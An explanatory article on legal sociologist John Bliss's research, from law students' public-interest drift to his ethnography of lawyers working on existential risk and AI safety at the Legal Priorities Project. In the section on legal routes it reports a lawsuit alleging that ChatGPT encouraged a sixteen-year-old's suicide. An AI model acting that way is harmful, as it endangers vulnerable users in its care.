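# John Bliss on existential advocacy and lawyering for AI safety

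## Bliss's career and his earlier research on lawyers

John Bliss is a legal sociologist at the University of Denver's Sturm College of Law. He studies how people become lawyers and what lawyers contribute to social movements. His 2024 article, *Existential Advocacy*, is the first empirical study of lawyers who try to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies from destroying humanity's future. His questions for those lawyers came largely from his earlier long study of law students and from an existing debate among legal scholars over whether lawyers help or hinder the causes they take up.

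Bliss studied anthropology at the University of Washington before turning to law. He earned a law degree at Berkeley in 2010, working in asylum and workers' rights clinics as a student, and stayed to complete a PhD in Jurisprudence and Social Policy in 2016. After two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, he joined the Denver faculty in 2018. According to his faculty page, the University of Denver's *John Bliss*, he has concentrated on AI since 2021. His University of Denver curriculum vitae says that he sat on a Colorado Senate task force on AI in 2024 and 2025, and that his book on the AI safety movement is due in 2027. It also lists a senior research fellowship in 2022–23 at the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), the non-profit where he did the fieldwork for "Existential Advocacy", which made him something of a colleague of the lawyers he wrote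 about.

### Hired guns and cause lawyers

The standard ideal for American lawyers is to press the client's case as hard as the rules allow and set aside their own opinion of it. Defenders of this ideal point out that clients with unpopular causes then don't need the lawyer's moral approval. Critics say it turns the lawyer into a hired gun. Cause lawyers reject the ideal and do legal work out of their own moral or political commitment to a cause, not only to serve a client. Austin Sarat and Stuart Scheingold, the scholars who did most to describe cause lawyers, called them a "deviant strain" within the profession.

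In *The Professional Identity* (2016), an article for the Harvard magazine The Practice, Bliss noted a common complaint about this debate, that hardly anyone had gathered evidence on how lawyers actually relate to their role. He had been gathering such evidence since 2008. Over six years he followed 66 students in three cohorts at one elite law school with a strong public-interest reputation, and conducted 153 interviews. He also attended career events and observed the recruiting programme at which law firms interview students in a hotel near campus. He used the material in his dissertation, *The Dynamics of the Professional Self*, and then in two articles.

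### Role distancing

In *Divided Selves*, Bliss (2017) looked at how close students felt to the role they were training for. He took the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed that people become absorbed in some roles but deliberately hold back in other roles, treating them as something they perform and not as part of who they are. Goffman called this role distancing.

To study this, Bliss devised an exercise he calls identity mapping. About half an hour into an interval, he gave the student a sheet of paper with a large circle representing the student's identity. The student drew smaller circles inside it for their roles in daily life, placing those that mattered most to their sense of self nearest the centre. Bliss specified only one role, that of future lawyer. He measured each circle's distance from the centre in centimetres to compare maps across years and groups, but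 he got his richest material from discussing the map with the student afterwards.

The maps varied with students' career plans. Students who wanted public-interest or government work, and stuck to it, placed their lawyer circle near the center in both their first and second years, often overlapping with circles for politics, race, religion or family. One student, whom Bliss calls Laura, hoped to work on death penalty appeals or represent defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer. She labelled her lawyer circle "good advocate" and placed it among circles for being Catholic, Latina and a member of her family.

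Students who had aimed at large corporate firms from the start tended to move their lawyer circle outward between the first and second years, and few of them minded. One student, Sam, put it at the far edge and said he had come to law school to get a job. The unhappy students were those who had arrived wanting public-interest work and then took positions at large firms. Their lawyer circle often moved from the centre to the edge, and they said they felt like frauds in a role they meant to play for only a few years.

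Bliss ties the distance to what students want from the role. Students feel close to the role when it expresses their politics or their loyalty to a community. They distance themselves from it when they see it as a source of income and training, and this distance is painful if they also disapprove of the work. Comparing groups cannot establish that the job produces the distance, since students who already saw law as a livelihood may have preferred the firms. The students who changed course are better evidence, because Bliss could follow the change in the same people. However, there were only 18 of them, and the study ran through the recession and its aftermath. Sam cited "self-preservation" as a reason for treating the job as a source of income.

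### Public interest drift

The second article is mainly about those 18 students. They had moved away from an initial plan to do public-interest work, a change legal scholars call public interest drift. Older surveys had documented this drift. At Harvard, 70% of entering students preferred public-interest careers, but by the third year only 2% planned to take such a job. At Denver, the share fell from 33% to about 17%.

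Students themselves attribute the drift to debt, but researchers have repeatedly failed to find a strong statistical link between what students owe and which jobs they choose. The salary gap between the sectors matters more, but not enough to explain a drift this large. Most scholars have therefore blamed the first-year classroom, where professors question students about court cases in front of the class and train them to set aside their moral and political reactions in favour of legal doctrine. A few sceptics doubt that there is any drift to explain, because they think many students who profess public-interest ambitions on arrival are just saying what sounds good.

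Bliss (2018), in *From Idealists to Hired Guns?*, reconstructed the decision stage by stage and disagreed with both camps. He found that students who arrived wanting to do public-interest work were sincere but vague about it. They formed tight cliques, looked down on "corporate" classmates as sellouts, and assured one another that they would never waver. Lawyers who spoke at career events added to the pressure by warning that an internship at a firm could count against an applicant later. In private the students were much less sure, and several compared the research interviews to therapy because they had so few other places to admit doubt.

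By the end of the first year, most of the students still disapproved of large firms, but they applied to them anyway, in good part because of when employers hire. Firms recruit at the end of the summer after the first year, while public-interest employers generally hire in the third year or later, often through competitive fellowships that last a year or two. Students who skipped the firms' interviews would be passing up a well-paid and fairly secure job for one that might never appear. One student said she felt she had to jump on one of the passing trains or be left behind. Fear of debt also pushed students to apply, whatever the size of the debt. Bliss points to an experiment at New York University's law school, where students more often chose public-interest work if the school waived tuition up front than if it promised to forgive their loans after years of service. The students who applied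 to firms told themselves they were only finding out what the firms were like.

Bliss thinks much of the change happened next, when students with résumés full of advocacy had to explain, in as many as twenty short interviews in a week, why they wanted to practise commercial law. To explain how this changed them, he draws on the psychologist Daryl Bem, who argued that people with unsettled attitudes infer them from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. One student had claimed an interest in litigation because he thought the firms wanted to hear it. "Because I was saying it so much I started to believe it," he told Bliss.

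The new story rarely took hold completely. Psychologists call the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes cognitive dissonance, and expect people to reduce it by changing the attitudes. These students softened towards the firms enough to accept their offers, but many went on calling themselves sellouts and doubted their own excuses. Nearly all said they would return to public-interest work after a few years. Some will, but a national survey of legal careers that Bliss cites gives little encouragement: of the lawyers who had started at the largest firms, 7.2% were in public-interest practice by their twelfth year. (The figure covers everyone who started there, including the many who never planned to leave for such work.)

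Bliss came to see the choice of employer as only part of the problem. He worries as much about what he calls professional identity drift, in which new lawyers stop attaching any personal or civic meaning to their work. He argues that law schools should teach first-year students about legal careers before recruiters arrive, and that firms could start hiring a semester later.

None of this rules out classroom teaching as a partial cause of drift. Bliss mostly studied what happened outside the classroom, and he concedes that he cannot say how first-year teaching prepared students for the interviews. He also cannot clearly separate the students who drifted from those who stayed, since many who stayed described the same haste and ignorance and called their decision a close one. This is a serious gap in any account of why people drift. His evidence is stronger against the idea that the first year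 converts students, because those who still expected firm lawyers to be "evil" and "soulless" when recruiting began had hardly been won over by their professors.

Legal scholar Scott Cummings reviewed the article in December 2019 for Jotwell, an online journal in which academics recommend recent work. His review, *How Does Law School Matter in the Pursuit of Public Interest Careers?*, started from the conventional wisdom that law schools, especially elite ones, are hostile to students who want such careers.

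Bliss has since studied the question abroad. "Becoming Global Lawyers?" (2021) compares young lawyers in the United States and China, and he worked in Mandarin for the Chinese part. Its subject is civic professionalism, roughly the sense that practising law carries public responsibilities. He has also published on the ethics of secret client recordings (2020). "Rebellious Lawyers for Fair Housing" (2021) covers the early housing campaign of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and is part of a second line of research on how movements come to use lawyers and the law.

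### Do lawyers help their causes?

Scholars of that subject have long disagreed about how much litigation can change society. Pessimists use Scheingold's phrase "myth of rights" for the belief that court victories change society by themselves. Officials can ignore a right that judges declare, opponents can organise against it, and lawsuits may use up effort the movement needed for organising and legislation. Critics have made this argument against the lawyers of the civil rights movement in particular.

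Derrick Bell, who had worked on school desegregation cases, made a different criticism in his 1976 article "Serving Two Masters". He argued that civil rights lawyers put their own ideal ahead of their clients' wishes when they kept pressing for racially integrated schools, because many of the Black parents they represented cared more about the quality of the schools. Bliss organised "Existential Advocacy" around these two concerns, which he calls efficacy (whether the lawyers achieve anything) and accountability (whom they answer to).

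Some scholars concluded that lawyers should step back and let the people affected lead. More recent research suggests that the critics caricatured movement lawyers, many of whom already treat lawsuits as one tool among several. Scholars use the term "integrated advocacy" for combining litigation with legislation, organising, research and work on public opinion. The standard example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Drawing on Cummings's research, Bliss describes how the movement used local legislative campaigns to win over the public while its lawyers brought test cases. The growing demand for reform may have made it easier for the Supreme Court to decide *Obergefell v. Hodges* as it did in 2015, a step that would once have seemed very bold, and easier for the public to accept the ruling. Bliss claims only that the approach seems to work in some contexts.

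Integrated advocacy also addresses Bell's criticism, because lawyers embedded in a movement have to listen to its members. But this assumes a community that can organise and respond to its lawyers, and the people whom Bliss's AI safety lawyers most want to protect have not been born.

### Existential risk and the ideas around it

Those lawyers work on existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose a worthwhile future in some other way. Many of them share the longtermist view that the interests of future generations deserve serious moral weight today. A "strong" version of longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions. The lawyers choose what to work on using the method of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort or money does the most good.

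Bliss draws on *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, to gauge the size of the danger. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. These are best guesses, which Ord offers mainly to compare threats and to keep people from dismissing those vaguely labelled "unlikely". His one-in-six estimate already includes a halving of the risk, because he assumes that humanity will start to take the problem seriously. Bliss warns that such estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction, and notes that William MacAskill, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, puts the total far lower, probably below 1%.

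## How the lawyers in "Existential Advocacy" choose goals and make decisions

Bliss spent three years studying these lawyers. For five months in 2021 and 2022 he worked as an ethnographer at LPP, taking part in the group while recording how it worked. He observed 59 online meetings, from weekly staff meetings to research workshops, and LPP let him read its online discussions and internal documents. He also attended more than twenty conferences and workshops and interviewed 53 people, who between them worked full-time for 18 organisations.

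Bliss began each interview by asking how the person had become interested in existential risk. He then asked about the culture of their organisation, including how people handled disagreement and emotion, and then about legal strategy. He asked the lawyers how being a lawyer fitted with being an activist, much as he had once asked students how close they felt to the lawyer's role. He built his account from themes that recurred in his notes, without a hypothesis to test.

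### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

The Legal Priorities Project began as an idea in an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018. When it introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020, it listed four research areas: AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and how institutions make decisions.

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) spent its first year writing a research agenda and recruiting law students and young lawyers through summer fellowships and talks. In its second year it turned to advising policymakers. While Bliss was observing, LPP also set up a team for impact litigation, meaning lawsuits that aim to change law or policy as well as win something for the client. It hired a human rights attorney from Costa Rica, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer, but the team was soon spending more of its time on legal advice about proposed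 legislation and regulation. LPP was very small. About a dozen people came to staff meetings, and in its annual report for 2022 LPP put its core team at the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff.

LPP is now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with hubs in Washington and in Cambridge, England. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the staff became convinced that AI was the most important legal problem of the time and that there was too little rigorous legal research on it, so they stopped working on everything else. LawAI has one team for American law, one for EU law and one for longer-range ideas, such as designing AI systems that follow the law. It describes its mission as promoting security, welfare and the rule of law, and no longer refers to existential risk or future generations.

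### Choosing a cause

Bliss calls these lawyers' way of making decisions the priorities methodology. It starts with moral first principles about what counts as doing good. Many of the people he interviewed spoke of increasing well-being or reducing suffering, but most were reluctant to fully endorse utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Some half-jokingly called themselves two-thirds utilitarian, a phrase Bliss traces to the economist Tyler Cowen.

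The existential advocates next try to practise what effective altruists call cause neutrality, which means starting with no favourite cause and considering any problem in the world. Lawyers usually come to a cause because of who they are, what they believe or who asks for their help. Bliss considers cause neutrality a novel starting point for public interest lawyers, and it is novel as an ideal. But the Legal Priorities Project had done much of the narrowing before he arrived. Its launch post explained that longtermism influenced its approach and presented its four research areas as a consequence. So Bliss mostly observed people choosing from a fairly short list of risks.

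They rank the candidates by three criteria. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem already gets, which matters because the first efforts on a problem usually achieve more than later ones. Tractability is whether anyone can reduce the problem without doing comparable harm elsewhere. Even a very large problem can rank low on this basis. When a reader of the launch post asked why nuclear war wasn't on the list, LPP replied that it was considering nuclear security but that the subject might be less neglected than the others.

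LPP's move from pandemics to AI illustrates this ranking. Early in Bliss's study, LPP focused on engineered pandemics because they could kill enormous numbers of people, governments were paying little attention to them, and lawsuits looked like a workable way to stop unsafe laboratory practices. The staff considered AI just as threatening and also neglected, but they saw less that lawyers could do about it. AI moved up the ranking as new opportunities for legal and political action made it more tractable. The staff worked through such changes at what LPP called theory of change retreats, one of which Bliss attended for three days.

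The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) gave a fuller set of reasons in its annual report for 2022. Forecasters expected transformative AI sooner than before. ChatGPT and its successors had made policymakers take AI seriously, and researchers were starting to agree on useful measures, such as safety evaluations. LPP also thought it had already made much of the case for protecting future generations in general, so further research there would add less. Since the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to existential risk work, academics and officials had also become warier of longtermism.

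Some of these reasons conflict. If officials are suddenly interested in AI, lawyers can achieve more, but AI is also less neglected. LPP could answer that lawyers still had few specific proposals to offer, and LawAI does point to a gap in legal research. The three criteria don't settle how to weigh these effects against each other, so the staff had to use their judgment. The shift was also smaller than it may sound, since AI had headed LPP's list in 2020 and LPP named it first again in its research agenda, published in early 2021.

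### Choosing a strategy

Once they have a cause, the advocates work backward from it. LPP drew a theory-of-change map, a diagram that starts from the final goal and shows what would have to happen before each stage. Its final goal was a world in which humanity's long-term potential is safe. LPP's staff called this "far too vague to guide our decision-making", but it gave them something to connect the smaller goals to. In one chain that Bliss describes, policymakers would need to know and value research on existential risk. For that, LPP would need relationships with policymakers, and some of its affiliates would have to go into policy careers. Before that, it would need ties with organisations already doing policy work.

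Law has no privileged place on such a map. Until a few years before the study, many effective altruists saw almost no place for it, and advised law students to take well-paid jobs and donate the money. LPP's staff were more hopeful about law, but they had read the research on integrated advocacy and showed little sign of believing the "myth of rights". They also had to be ready to revise the map from the top down. When LPP came to expect powerful AI sooner, and probably from an American company, it planned to do more work on US law and to write more short reports for decision-makers, because academic papers take too long.

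The advocates then compare each possible action with its alternatives, including doing nothing. In Bliss's example, LPP was considering whether to submit formal comments on the UN Declaration on Future Generations. It discussed at length whether its input would change anything and what else the staff could do with the same hours.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose that a strong clause on existential risk would do 100 points of good, on whatever scale LPP uses. The clause has a 30% chance of making it into the declaration if LPP stays out and a 32% chance if LPP spends 100 hours on comments. The comments add only 2 points (2% of 100), because the clause had a 30% chance without them. Now suppose that LPP could use the same 100 hours to advise a regulator, and that this would raise the chance of a safety rule worth 60 points from 10% to 15%. The advice would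 add 3 points (5% of 60), so LPP should advise the regulator, even though commenting is better than doing nothing.

But if the comments raised the chance of the clause to 34%, they would add 4 points and LPP should write them. Nobody can estimate a small non-profit's influence on a UN text to within two percentage points. People can still use the exercise to avoid taking credit for things that would have happened without them, and to see which guess the decision depends on.

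Deliberation also takes time. Bliss doesn't say what the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) decided about the comments, though LPP listed unpublished research on the declaration in its report on its 2022 work. Under "issues and mistakes" in that report, LPP admitted that discussions of its theory of change had lasted several months and had sometimes made it hard for staff to connect their own goals with the organisation's.

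### Reviewing results

The last step is to check whether an action worked and revise the plan. The advocates describe this as Bayesian updating, or adjusting a probability as new evidence comes in. They also try to run experiments. In one LPP project, real judges were to decide the same cases about catastrophic risks under different laws, so researchers could compare how well the laws worked. LPP also wanted to judge a proposed law mainly by its effect on the most dangerous scenario it could influence, and to ask forecasters to estimate that effect. It warned that the idea might fail entirely.

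Measuring success is much harder here than in most public interest work. One person told Bliss that cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe from 15% to 10% would be a major win, but nobody could observe such a change, let alone work out who caused it. In 2022, LPP could count more ordinary results, such as seven peer-reviewed papers accepted for publication and an average score of 9.1 out of 10 when it asked participants whether they would recommend its summer institute. These are reasonable measures for a young organisation to track, but they provide very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

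Few public interest lawyers plan this formally. Bliss cites a 2008 study by the legal scholar Deborah Rhode, who found that only 14% of public interest law organisations used "extensive" formal processes to make decisions. Rhode and others had urged such organisations to plan more rigorously, and Bliss thinks the existential advocates have taken this advice to an extreme. The comparison is a little unfair to the other 86%, because an organisation with clients facing eviction or deportation can't begin by considering every problem in the world, whereas LPP had no clients waiting for it. Bliss shows that LPP planned unusually carefully, but not that it chose well, because Rhode's figure doesn't establish that formal planning leads to better results.

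### Four norms and what they cost

The method requires people to be ready to abandon work they may have spent years on. Bliss found four norms in the group's daily life that help them do this, and his interviewees were open about the drawbacks.

Bliss came across uncertainty everywhere. LPP's staff often had long discussions about how much existential risk matters, and people in this community are suspicious of anyone who sounds too sure. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum generally begin with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are in what follows. The drawback is indecision, because discussions wander and an organisation can change course too often. One person pointed out that an organisation eventually has to commit to a path for a while. Talking this way about uncertainty also goes down badly in government, so the advocates do less of it there, and officials may think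 they are more confident than they are.

Bliss calls another norm deliberative rationality, which draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The advocates try to rely on the slow kind, because they worry that strong feelings would draw them towards familiar causes where they could do less good. Some described a "missing mood", meaning that they believe billions of lives are at stake but don't feel emotion in proportion. One had worked in animal welfare, where colleagues often cried together in meetings, and missed being emotionally drawn to a cause. Others donate to charities that fight global poverty, partly to give their feelings an outlet. LPP debated whether to keep calling itself "rational" in public, because some members thought the word implied that other people weren't.

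Bliss was most impressed by what he calls supportive dissent. At LPP's meetings someone would often suggest a round of counterarguments, and he wrote in his notes that the readiness to question assumptions went far beyond what he was used to in academia. Colleagues were also very warm toward one another. They opened weekly meetings with achievements and thanks, and responded to comments with on-screen hearts and clapping hands. People who feel liked may find it easier to take an objection as criticism of their idea rather than of them. One person worried that the group could become too nice to disagree. LPP evidently saw some risk of this too, as it surveyed its staff and wrote a report on becoming more critical of one another's work.

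The existential advocates try to limit their group identity, while most movements encourage a strong one. Even people who worked full-time in the field hesitated to call themselves effective altruists or longtermists, because they thought a label creates pressure to conform and hostility to outsiders. They identified with a way of reasoning. "We unite around our epistemic norms," one told Bliss. He had expected a group devoted to finding the right priorities to look down on everyone with the wrong ones, and was surprised by how rarely he heard this. Limiting group identity also weakens the sense of belonging. One person who had joined protests for criminal justice reform remembered their certainty and "clear enemy", and found no equivalent warmth in effective altruism, but was grateful for its focus on reasoning, which the protests had lacked.

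### How far the evidence goes

The 53 interviews give Bliss good grounds for saying that these norms exist beyond LPP. His evidence of the method in practice is narrower, because nearly all his examples of actual decisions come from that one small organisation. Much of the rest is self-description, and people who value open-mindedness will tend to describe themselves as open-minded. The staff also knew that Bliss was taking notes. His observation of 59 meetings over five months helps, since it's hard to keep up an act for that long. But readers can't check his reading of the confidential internal documents, which include the theory-of-change map and a report on litigation strategy. Bliss also leaves out details of specific projects unless he had permission to share them. LPP's public reports do support him on some points, such as the shift towards AI and the staff's willingness to change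 priorities.

Another difficulty is that Bliss became close to the people he studied. He discloses in the article that he moved from outside observer to active participant, that he still regularly attended LPP's meetings and contributed to its strategy, and that he broadly agrees with its aims. He also presented early findings to the team and invited participants to comment on a draft. He acknowledges that this rapport probably coloured some of his interpretations. He doesn't mention his senior research fellowship at LPP, which LPP described as a one-year residency in a report that also listed "Existential Advocacy" among its academic papers. His University of Denver curriculum vitae dates his affiliation with LPP, now LawAI, to 2021, the year the fieldwork began. The affiliation continues today, according to his LawAI staff page, *Prof John Bliss*.

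Ethnographers often become members of the groups they study, and LPP might not have shown so much to a stranger. Bliss suggests that his portrait is less likely to be flattering because the advocates are so committed to inviting criticism. But a sympathetic observer might exaggerate that commitment, so it is weak evidence that his other findings are accurate.

Critics dispute this finding. Bliss cites "Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper by the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. By his account, critics say that the community is unwelcoming to certain objections, particularly to its methods and to the priority it gives to existential risk and AI, and that it has become a monoculture despite all the talk of dissent. Bliss replies that he saw people at LPP regularly debate the most basic ideas behind their work.

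Both could be right, because a group can argue freely about its premises and still mostly recruit people who accept them. The Legal Priorities Project's figures for 2022 are some evidence of this. It received 79 applications for its senior research posts and hired one person. It said that most applicants were too new to its priorities, and that its main bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers who already knew longtermism or existential risk. For its summer institute, which it designed for newcomers, 85% of applicants had little or no previous exposure to longtermism, but only 40% of those who attended did. Applicants familiar with longtermism may have been stronger in other ways, and knowing about it is not the same as believing in it. Bliss's interviews can't settle the question, because he spoke to people working in the field and not to those who had left it or been turned away.

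## Whom these lawyers answer to, and how the profession could take part

A lawyer normally answers to a client, who can complain, settle or hire someone else. The people existential advocates most want to protect belong to future generations and can do none of these things. They "don't get to chime in because: no time travel," one advocate told Bliss.

### Duties to a client and duties to a cause

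American legal ethics mostly concerns duties to clients. The American Bar Association publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct as a template for state codes. Under these rules, the client decides whether to settle, and lawyers must watch for conflicts between the client's interests and their own commitments. They contain very little about duties to a cause, a constituency or the public. Bliss finds such duties mainly in the preamble, which calls on lawyers to act as public citizens and to care about how well the justice system works.

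A case brought to protect future people could easily work against the client's interests. Suppose a technician falls ill after a leak at a laboratory that modifies viruses. A lawyer takes the case, hoping for a ruling that would force all such laboratories to become safer. The laboratory offers the technician a large sum to settle quietly. The technician should probably accept, but the settlement would do almost nothing for future generations, because it would set no precedent and keep the leak out of the news. The decision is the technician's, but clients rely on their lawyer's advice, and a lawyer who believes billions of lives are at stake has a strong reason to advise against settling.

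In an internal report, the staff of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) wrote that they wanted to avoid what had happened in some civil rights cases, where lawyers overrode their plaintiffs' interests. Derrick Bell had made much the same complaint about school desegregation. Most of the people Bliss interviewed worried more about what they owed to the cause and the public.

### Looking for a name

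At an LPP meeting, Bliss suggested names for the kind of accountability these lawyers had in mind, including "first-principle accountability", since they start from moral commitments. Members thought this left out their methods for maximising impact, and one preferred "internal accountability". Future people can't give a lawyer direct feedback as living people can, so the advocates would have to rely on the integrity of their own moral reasoning. This is an honest description of their situation, but it amounts to lawyers supervising themselves. The lawyers Bell criticised could also have met this standard, because they sincerely believed in integration.

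Bliss also tried the term "astronomical value accountability", based on an estimate that ten quadrillion people could live in the future. Members thought it implied strong longtermism, which most of them doubted. "Future generation accountability" better matched the compassion they expressed for future people, but it left out their concern for people alive now.

Some members objected to any claim to "represent" future people. A representative is a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interests, and they thought nobody could have that duty to a person who can't communicate. That goes too far, because courts sometimes appoint guardians for the unborn beneficiaries of family trusts, who can't communicate either. But a judge chooses the guardian and can remove them, and the beneficiary's interest is fairly definite, usually a share of the money. Nobody appointed the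 existential advocates, and they have to work out for themselves what future people would want.

### What future people would want

The advocates gave two answers. One was that future people will want to survive and have a minimum of well-being. The other was that people today should avoid irreversible choices, because human values have changed so much over the centuries that later generations may dislike whatever is fixed in place now. Both answers are reasons to prevent extinction and permanent dictatorship.

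These principles help less when lawyers have to choose between laws. A treaty that gave one international agency permanent control over the world's most powerful computers might protect basic needs by making extinction less likely. But if nobody could ever remove the agency, it might also become the kind of lasting tyranny that Toby Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Constitutional rights for future generations raise a milder version of this problem, because they are meant to make a decision hard for later people to undo. The advocates could prefer laws that expire or that legislators must review, but the principle of keeping options open doesn't settle how much danger to accept in return for flexibility.

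Neither answer explains why extinction would wrong the people it prevented from existing, a question Bliss leaves to philosophers. Many of his interviewees reasoned that future people could vastly outnumber the living, so extinction would be a great harm even if each possible life had only a small value, provided those lives tended to be worth living.

### People alive now

A few advocates played down accountability to the living. One thought it "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, because they tend to ignore unlikely dangers and distant generations. Another argued that democracies are less inclusive than they seem, because they count only the preferences of living people. But most advocates wanted to answer to living people too. Some feared that answering only to an abstract population would lead them to apply their method in self-serving ways.

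To guard against this, they compared costs. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, has estimated that some health programmes in Guinea save a life for about every $4,500 donated. So when the advocates discussed spending $5,000 on an event about future generations, they reminded themselves that the money could instead save a child from a preventable illness.

This comparison vividly shows what is lost when an event is useless, but it can't restrain anyone who gives future lives full weight. If 10^16 people could live in the future, an event that cut the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion would save a thousand lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^-13 = 1,000). Nobody could ever check whether the event had done so, and anyone who trusts this calculation will hold the event every time. The comparison also gives the child's family no say in the decision.

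Critics go further and argue that work on existential risk distracts from existing injustice and suffering, and serves the fantasies of billionaire donors. Bliss considers much of this public criticism shallow and inaccurate. His interviewees replied that a catastrophe would also kill and injure people alive today, and would probably hurt poor people most. They added that measures against extinction often help prevent smaller disasters, which are more likely. Bliss notes that effective altruists still give more money to global health and poverty than to any other cause.

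The reply shows that the two concerns overlap, but lawyers still have to divide their time. Time spent on AI legislation can't also go to someone's eviction case, and the priorities methodology is meant for making such choices. Advocates told Bliss that some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because these seemed to divert attention from their own people's problems. In January 2023 Bliss was asked a similar question after a talk to McGill EA x Law, a group interested in law and effective altruism. According to the group's summary, which he reviewed, he answered that most policies lack evidence and that effective altruists at least set specific goals and metrics for themselves. He accepted that they might still push for things that local people don't see as a priority.

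Bliss suspects that the advocates' own backgrounds affect their choices. They are disproportionately white, male and graduates of elite universities, and he suggests that such people may grasp present suffering less fully and so turn more readily to the future. He therefore wants the movement to diversify, to make it more legitimate and to help its members notice what they are missing. He especially wants to hear from people whose lives already resemble the permanent dystopias that researchers worry about.

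An LPP member from Kenya led an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi. Some of them initially found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given the poverty, hunger and corruption around them. By the end, according to the member's own survey, they rated people in the far future as deserving the greatest concern. Several of the students later took jobs in the field, and Bliss sees such programmes as a way to include more people. But the students adopted the movement's priorities, and a better test of accountability would be whether the movement changed its priorities when students like these disagreed.

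### The legal routes

Most of the ways Bliss thinks lawyers could help don't require them to represent future people. Lawyers could ask a court to stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous product, or argue that exposing people to an existential risk is itself a civil wrong. According to McGill EA x Law, litigators were also considering liability for dangerous laboratories and for companies that make DNA to order. LPP wrote in internal documents on litigation that even a defeat in court can educate the public or attract funding. But the client would get no compensation, which is another reason to worry about the technician in the example above.

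Courts usually require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, so it's easier to sue over harm to a particular person. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Lawsuits like this might make companies more careful in general, which is part of what existential advocates want. But the Raines have their own claim, and their lawyers' first duty is to them.

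Enforcing existing safety rules against a particular laboratory is more modest, because a judge can decide whether the laboratory broke a rule without estimating the chance of human extinction.

At the other extreme, lawyers could try to win future generations a right to life, or standing (the right to bring a case). Bliss cites research by LPP that found references to future generations in 81 national constitutions, and he sees promise in recent climate cases. His most striking example is a 2021 decision in which Germany's Constitutional Court held part of the national climate law unconstitutional and referred to a duty of care for future generations. However, the court ruled in favor of living people, to protect their own freedom from the drastic emissions cuts they might face after 2030, and it held that people not yet born have no fundamental rights of their own. In the United States,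 a federal appeals court dismissed a climate case by 21 young people in 2020 because it didn't think courts could give them a remedy.

Legislation and regulation have achieved more, though some of the gains didn't last. A 2022 American law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, requires federal agencies to assess existential risk. In 2023, President Biden ordered several agencies to address AI's dangers, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk systems, and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. EU lawmakers have since delayed and slimmed down key provisions, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

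California acted on its own in September 2025, when its governor signed SB 53. The law requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, a threshold far short of extinction. This supports the advocates' claim that the same measures can protect both present and future people.

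International soft law, meaning agreements that states can't enforce, is the least forceful of these routes. LPP had once debated submitting comments on the Declaration on Future Generations, which UN member states adopted in September 2024. The declaration isn't binding, but one advocate defended such documents because they help "inform the common language that people use" about the future and its dangers. Another admitted that countries hadn't respected the international health regulations during the Covid pandemic, although those regulations are binding.

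### Posner's complaint

All these routes require lawyers to persuade judges or officials to act on a probability. One person who worked with policymakers guessed that 99.5% of them didn't seriously believe humans could go extinct in the next hundred years. Others worried that judges have little training in quantitative subjects, but also hoped that judges who are used to protecting political minorities might see future people as another such minority.

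In his 2004 book "Catastrophe", Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, blamed the whole legal profession for failing to help prevent catastrophes. He thought lawyers were held back by their ignorance of science and mathematics, and by a culture of assuming whatever helps the client and then trying to persuade others of it, rather than testing whether a claim is true as a scientist would. He thought they needed to understand that even a very unlikely harm can deserve legal attention if it would be large enough. He wanted law schools to recruit more students with scientific backgrounds and teach the others some basic science, and so produce a class of "catastrophic risk lawyers".

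Bliss sees the existential advocates as the exception that Posner hoped for. They look for counterarguments and try to revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. But most of them learned to reason this way from effective altruism and don't have a scientific background, so they answer only part of Posner's complaint. A lawyer who reasons carefully about probabilities may still be unable to judge a virologist's estimate, and a bad estimate will spoil the calculation. Lawyers are also limited in how scientific they can be in court. LPP's staff could offer counterarguments in a meeting, but a lawyer who volunteered the best arguments against a client in court would be betraying that client.

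### A broad movement or a small group of experts

Scholars of integrated advocacy favour broad movements, both to make legal victories last and to keep lawyers accountable. Sociologists have found that organisers build movements with mobilizing frames, which draw people to an issue through elements such as a shared identity, strong emotion and certainty. Bliss observes that the advocates' norms are almost exactly the opposite. The advocates hesitate to give themselves a name, distrust strong feelings and keep reminding one another that they could be wrong.

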